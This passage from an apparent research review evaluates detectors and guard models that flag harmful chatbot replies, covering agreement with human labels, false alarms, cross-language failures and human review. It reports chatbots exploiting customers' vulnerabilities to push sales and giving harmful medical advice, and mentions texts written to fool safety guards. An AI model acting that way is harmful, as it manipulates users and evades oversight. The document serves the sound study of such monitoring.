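A large language model can judge replies using a written rubric of definitions and scoring rules, instead of learning from thousands of labelled examples. Moore and colleagues gave their model the target message, the three messages before it and a definition of each code. The model scored how well the message matched the code from 0 to 10, and most codes required a score of at least 7. The table shows how closely judges of this kind agree with people, measured by kappa.

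| Task | Agreement between people | Model against people |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour by Replika | Above 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 28 codes in delusional conversations | 0.613 | 0.566 |
| Using a customer's vulnerability to push an option | 0.69 | 0.89 |

In the first two rows, the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The human coders in both studies were the researchers, who knew their own definitions well, so these figures don't measure agreement with independent clinicians. The 0.89 in the last row is inflated because it covers only replies on which both annotators agreed.

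A detector with good average agreement can still raise many false alarms for rare and serious harms. Moore and colleagues required a score of at least 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence. Even so, they rejected 51 (38%) of the 133 messages the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts. They didn't check every unmarked message, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

The last row also depends on information that an outside observer lacks. Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models playing customer-service chatbots, and labelled them using two language models that were told which option the operator wanted to sell. Other language models, given only the conversation, had an average accuracy of at most 62% on test sets where guessing would give 50%. These were different models from the two used for labelling, so the missing information may not explain the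 whole difference.

Smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples did better, reaching 79% accuracy from the reply alone. This suggests that exploitation leaves some trace in the wording, such as "considering how tight things are" before a sales pitch. But the classifiers did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data, so they had partly learned wording tied to particular situations.

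At 79% accuracy, the classifier would also raise many false alarms if exploitation is rare. If 50 of 1,000 replies were exploitative, and the classifier were equally accurate on exploitative and non-exploitative replies, it would catch about 40 and wrongly flag about 200 others. Jiang and colleagues left out replies on which their two judges disagreed, so the test probably contained fewer borderline cases than real conversations do.

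### Panels of judges and tests by clinicians

Using several models as judges can reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. For each kind of harm, No-Harm-Jury gives its five models a definition and three example questions, along with the medical question and the answer. This takes 35 requests per answer. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use the median of the five scores, so a single extreme score has little effect. In one case, one model scored an answer 0.30 for informational harm, but the other four scored it at least 0.50, and the median was 0.60.

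The models' scores differed considerably. Gemma scored social harm at 2.08 times the panel's average, while a Qwen model built for programming scored informational harm at only 0.40 times the average. A median smooths out such differences, but it also hides a subtle harm that only one model detects. Nemotron scored privacy harm at 2.33 times the average, yet the panel's median reached the privacy threshold in only one of 2,849 answers. Nemotron may have been right or oversensitive, and there is no way to tell without labels from physicians.

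The panel flagged 13.4% of answers to questions about patient cases and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. Three quarters of the flags on patient cases involved informational harm, so the test provides little evidence about emotional harm. Some flags may be false alarms. The instructions described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "minor concerns", but the threshold for a flag was 0.4. The panel flagged one example answer mainly for not discussing other possible diagnoses, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa concede that this flag may be a mistake.

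Clinicians can provide the missing standard. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa describe NOHARM, a test of medical advice with 1,100 tasks and 12,747 expert annotations. In up to 24.6% of cases, the AI systems gave advice that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An omitted warning leaves no words to flag, so a detector has to check the reply against what a good answer would have included. However, NOHARM tests the systems that give advice, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa did not run their panel on it. Farinhas and colleagues' conversations with psychologists, described in the previous section, are closer to a clinician-made test of detectors, but they cover users' messages instead of chatbots' replies.

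### Silencing useful replies

A detector that is too sensitive to emotional harm can itself harm users. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts and acknowledging the feelings behind them can help people. A detector that flags every mention of death or despair would block replies that do this and leave the user with a stock message. Current category lists make this mistake easy. For example, OpenAI's self-harm category includes content that merely "depicts" self-harm.

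Signs of emotional dependence are also much more common than visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They labelled 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, allowing several labels per message. They found at least one of these behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%), but harm arising from the relationship with the chatbot in only about 12 (10.5%). An operator who intervened in all 72 would therefore interrupt at least 60 in which the researchers saw no harm. The most frequent label was for sharing details of one's private life, which is also much of what people do when they confide in someone.

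Language models could recognise most of these behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup reached an F1 of 0.70 for the behaviour and a macro F1 of 0.80. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the best setup for each behaviour using the same data they scored it on, and gave the models up to five later messages that a live filter wouldn't have. No setup found any cases of the two rarest behaviours, one of which was saying that the chatbot made other people unnecessary. The team recommends responding to recurring patterns instead of isolated signs, and intervening more strongly as the risk grows.

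Relationship advice raises a similar difficulty. In *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), three annotators judged whether replies helped someone manipulate another person, and their agreement was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The labels for manipulative tactics did not show whether a reply helped a victim understand manipulation or helped the manipulator, so a filter based on them could block explanations that victims need.

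Detectors may also flag blunt advice as harmful. Juneja and Lomidze associate expressing disapproval or disappointment with setting boundaries and reducing harm, and they found that Replika hardly ever did it. A detector that penalises disapproval will favour the warm, agreeable replies that caused harm in their simulations. To check for this, a test set needs both blunt but helpful replies and kind but dangerous ones.

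## How far can the labels and scores be trusted?

A detector learns from people's labels, and people can reasonably disagree about whether blunt advice is harmful. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured such disagreement on 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They asked 123 raters in the US to judge the last reply in every conversation, then removed 19 raters for careless work. That left 104 judgements per reply, compared with three to five in most projects.

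The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" meant the reply was labelled unsafe. Just over 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the expert considered the reply unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. The experts may have noticed dangers that other people missed, or their rules may be stricter than most users want, but the labels alone don't show which.

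### Who disagrees, and about what

Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within each ethnic group, but the result depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability score, and white raters agreed most by two measures of how widely votes were spread. Multiracial raters agreed least by those two measures, but there were only 13 of them.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to rate 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in self-harm incidents. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

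These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% counting combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Prompts involving crime, self-harm or harm to children got higher ratings, and those linked to psychological or social harm got lower ones, other features being equal. If people judge replies the same way, majority labels will tend to understate emotional harm.

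People differed more than their traits suggest. GPT-5 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of 19.5 points when given 100 of that person's other ratings, compared with 25.6 points when given the group's average ratings instead. People therefore disagree in fairly consistent ways, not just through carelessness.

### What a majority label hides

A majority vote labels a reply "safe" whether nobody objects to it or 40% of people find it harmful. With few annotators, the label for the disputed reply also depends on who is on the panel. About 35% of random three-person panels would label it "unsafe".

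The choice among several labels is even less stable. Suppose ten annotators read the timetable reply. Four mark only anger, three mark only blame, and three consider it harmless. Seven of the ten find the reply harmful, but neither label has a majority, so voting on each label separately gives the reply no label. If one annotator switches from anger to blame, the leading label changes, though seven annotators still find the reply harmful. The Twitter annotators described earlier also agreed much more on whether an utterance was malevolent than on its category.

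There is still a good case for training a detector on a single written policy. An operator has to either show a reply or block it, and whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon shouldn't depend on the user's tolerance for such content. A policy also lets a reviewer check whether a label is correct. Some disagreement is error, and Aroyo and colleagues concede that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from mistakes and poor task design.

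The argument for keeping raters' disagreement is that a policy also reflects somebody's judgement. If people who have experienced abuse recognise it sooner, a majority vote may overrule the users a filter should protect. A dataset can keep every vote while the operator still applies one rule. The operator could block insults when half of raters object, but self-harm advice when a fifth do. Choosing these thresholds is still a policy decision, but people can see what was decided.

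### Detectors trained on tweets and used on chatbots

Even labels that everyone accepts may come from a different kind of text than the detectors are used on. Zhang trained detectors on people's tweets and ran them on chatbot replies. One detector classified each reply as malevolent or not, and another, MCRF, identified the most common categories.

| Chatbot | Replies flagged | Most frequent labels |
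|---|---|---|
| Blenderbot | 8.30% | Anger, privacy invasion, self-hurt |
| DialoGPT | 9.94% | Arrogance, detachment, disgust |
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 10.52% | Arrogance, anger, privacy invasion |

The sequence-to-sequence model is an older design without the large-scale pretraining of the other two. Its published rate is higher than theirs, but Zhang describes it as lower in the text of the thesis and concludes that pretrained chatbots are more malevolent. Other sequence-to-sequence models in the thesis had lower rates, from 1.41% to 5.05%, but they were discussing films, which may be a milder subject.

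These rates don't describe ordinary use either, because Blenderbot and DialoGPT were answering dialogues from the malevolence test set, which contains far more hostility than most conversations. Zhang acknowledges that human judgement would be more reliable than the detector, but reports no human check of the flagged replies.

When harmful replies are rare, false alarms can make up most of the harm rate a detector reports. Suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones. If 10 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are harmful, the detector catches 8 of them and flags about 79 of the other 990. It therefore reports a rate of 8.7%, although the true rate is 1%, and only about 9% of its flags are correct.

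| Truly harmful | Flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 9% |
| 2% | 9.4% | 17% |
| 5% | 11.6% | 34% |

A chatbot that never wrote anything harmful would still have a measured rate of 8% because of false alarms. Doubling the true rate from 1% to 2% would raise the measured rate by only 0.7 points, and a small change in the false-alarm rate could raise it just as much. If a detector wrongly flags one chatbot's style as rude slightly more often than another's, it may rank the two incorrectly.

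If the detector's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

On tweets, the BERT detector described earlier caught an estimated 62% of malevolent utterances and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. The next table applies the formula to Zhang's results, first with those error rates and then with the false-alarm rate raised to 8%.

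| Chatbot | Flagged | True rate if false alarms are 5% | True rate if false alarms are 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blenderbot | 8.30% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| DialoGPT | 9.94% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 10.52% | 9.7% | 4.7% |

If the false-alarm rate were three points higher, Blenderbot's estimated rate would fall to about a tenth. Nobody knows the detector's false-alarm rate on these chatbots, so we can't tell from the flagged replies how malevolent the chatbots were. People could measure the detector's error rates by labeling a random sample of each chatbot's flagged and unflagged replies.

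### Guard models that disagree

Detectors can also give different verdicts on the same replies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) put 346 harmful questions to five language models, with and without Wikipedia documents to draw on. Three guard models then judged the replies. Agreement between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but ShieldGemma's kappa with each of them was only 0.47 or 0.48.

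One guard often passes replies that another flags. Llama Guard and WildGuard have a kappa of 0.66. Given how often each guard flags replies, this implies that both flagged about 56% of the replies that at least one of them flagged. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, that share is under 40%.

The guards' overall flag rates are fairly similar, but their rates for individual harms differ more. The table shows the share of replies that each guard flagged.

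| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma's low rates for fraud and financial crimes probably reflect its policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. It may apply those policies correctly and still miss harms that matter to the operator. Its high rate for chemical weapons could mean that it catches more harm or that it raises more false alarms. Measuring agreement between guards can't show which is true, and the study has no human safety labels for the replies.

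Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the main trends were generally the same whichever guard they used, but this isn't always true. The *SalamahBench* team gave three Arabic chatbots 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and used three guards to classify the replies. The table shows the share of replies that each guard labelled unsafe, counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

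| Chatbot | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 4.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Fanar 2 | 9.2% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Karnak 1 | 19.8% | 8.8% | 0.8% |

Karnak is the least safe chatbot according to Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, and the safest according to PolyGuard.

### Accuracy in other languages

Human labels suggest that PolyGuard is the one that is wrong. Two experts labelled 1,440 of the Arabic replies. They initially agreed 85.8% of the time (kappa 0.714), and a third expert resolved their disagreements. The table compares the guards with the final labels.

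| Detector | Accuracy | Harmful replies caught, violent crimes | Harmful replies caught, non-violent crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.3% | 22.4% |
| Calling every reply safe | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |

PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the harmful replies, so its accuracy is barely higher than a program that never flags anything would get. The majority vote was much less accurate than Qwen3Guard alone, because two weak guards can outvote it.

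The sample probably favours Qwen3Guard. The team selected about half of the replies because at least one guard had flagged them, and Qwen3Guard flags by far the most. Harmful replies that only Qwen3Guard flagged were therefore more likely to enter the sample than harmful replies that no guard flagged.

These figures also provide little evidence of how accurately guards classify text in Arabic dialects. The prompts were evenly divided among the six varieties, but the chatbots answered in standard Arabic 98.5% of the time. Karnak's average rate of unsafe replies across harm categories, as measured by Qwen3Guard, rose from 21.5% to 25.4% when the prompts were in dialect, but this concerns the chatbot's response to dialect rather than the guard's accuracy on it.

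RabakBench is a more direct test, because its texts themselves are in different languages. Chua and colleagues ran 13 detectors on the same 1,341 texts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The table shows F1 in per cent for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
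| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

WildGuard does well in Singlish but is nearly useless in Tamil, where its F1 is 2.3%. If almost all its Tamil flags were right, that score would mean it caught about 1% of the harmful texts. Some other models do better in Tamil than in Singlish. Llama Guard 4 has its best score in Tamil, and Qwen3Guard has its worst in Singlish.

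Even the highest scores are less impressive than they look. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than any detector's average. The scores show large failures to detect harm, but they are a poor measure of false alarms.

Detectors can raise false alarms, particularly on local idioms. Chua and colleagues give the example of "jump down MRT track", which people in Singapore say to express frustration (the MRT is the city's metro). Most of the detectors flag it as serious self-harm content.

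Some of the comparisons are also unfair, because language models wrote about a fifth of the texts to fool five existing detectors, including Llama Guard 3 and the AWS service. The team also copied the Singlish labels to the translations, although translating a text can make it milder or harsher. Neither problem could plausibly explain a drop from 78.9 to 2.3.

### Calibration and separate thresholds

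A detector is calibrated if its scores match the share of replies that are harmful, so that 80% of replies with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Developers can calibrate the scores using labelled replies, which helps an operator choose a threshold and identify uncertain cases. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't make the detector better at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones.

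Calibration also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a score of 0.5 correctly indicates a 50% chance of harm on data where a third of the texts are harmful. On a chatbot where 1% of replies are harmful, the same score would mean only about a 2% chance of harm, even if harmful and harmless replies looked just like the harmful and harmless texts in the original data. Developers therefore need a sample from the chatbot they want to monitor.

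There is little direct evidence of how much calibration helps. Zhang's method of correcting uncertain predictions, described earlier, raised macro F1 by only about half a point. Li and colleagues found that WildGuard's probabilities were closer to people's harm ratings than its yes-or-no verdicts were. The probabilities were off by an average of 36.4 points, the verdicts by 40.3, and random guesses by 38.6. This shows that a score can preserve information that is lost in a yes-or-no verdict, but it isn't a test of calibration. A verdict can only be 0 or 100, so it will always be far from a borderline rating.

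There is more evidence for setting a separate threshold for each category. Su and colleagues, for example, found that it greatly improved macro F1 on emotion labels. The Arabic results suggest it could help with harm too, because Qwen3Guard's rate of false flags differed between categories. It wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe replies about non-violent crimes and about 31% of those about sex-related crimes, where it also caught all 33 harmful replies.

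An operator could count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as harmful for some subjects but not others. For sex-related crimes, the choice depends on how many missed harmful replies the operator would accept to avoid false alarms. It also requires more data than this test provides, because even with all 33 harmful replies caught, the true detection rate could be as low as 90%.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

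Operators can also let the detector decide the clear cases and have people judge the rest. Zhang describes a framework for doing this, HMCEval, which she and her colleagues published in 2021. It is meant for testing chatbots, not for filtering live conversations, and works in three steps:

1. A BERT detector judges each utterance, and a second method estimates how likely that judgement is to be right.
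2. Another model predicts how long a person would take to judge the utterance, using features such as the dialogue's length and the worker's record.
3. An optimisation program assigns each utterance to the detector or a person. It maximises total confidence − λ × total human time, subject to a limit on how many utterances people can judge.

The setting λ determines how much human time matters. The program assumes that people are always right and that the detector takes no time. The table shows results on the Twitter test set.

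| Assignment | Accuracy | Human time, compared with judging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the detector | 86.2% | 0% |
| Half to people, chosen by confidence | 98.9% | 65% |
| Half to people, chosen by confidence and time | 98.5% | 50% |
| Half to people, chosen by time | 90.6% | 13.5% |
| Everything to people | 100% (assumed) | 100% |

The detector's confidence is useful for choosing which cases people should see, but the method of estimating it hardly matters. On the half of the utterances where it was most confident, the detector was right 97.8% of the time with the best method and 97.7% with BERT's ordinary softmax probability. Taking time into account saves a good deal of work but lowers accuracy by 0.4 points.

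The 98.5% accuracy depends heavily on the assumption that people never make mistakes. It implies that the detector was right on about 97% of the utterances it kept and would have been right on about 75% of those it passed to people. If people were right on 90% of that more difficult half, overall accuracy would be about 93.5%, still clearly better than the detector alone.

The test also used human tweets, so it doesn't show whether the detector's confidence scores are reliable on chatbot replies. Even on tweets, the detector can be wrong with high confidence, as when it labelled a joke about committing eight treasonous acts and still not being in prison as malevolent. A system that sends only uncertain cases to people would miss this mistake.

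Reviewing half of all replies would be impractical for a popular chatbot, so an operator might have people check only the flagged ones. In the earlier example with 1% harmful replies, reviewers would check about 87 of every 1,000 replies. If they judged 90% of both the harmful and the harmless ones correctly, they would confirm about 7 of the 8 harmful replies and about 8 of the 79 false alarms. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 9% to about 48%.

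Reviewers who check only flagged replies would never see the two harmful replies that the detector missed. To find such cases, an operator also has to check a large random sample of unflagged replies. A sample of 100 from the 913 unflagged replies would include at least one of the two only about a fifth of the time.
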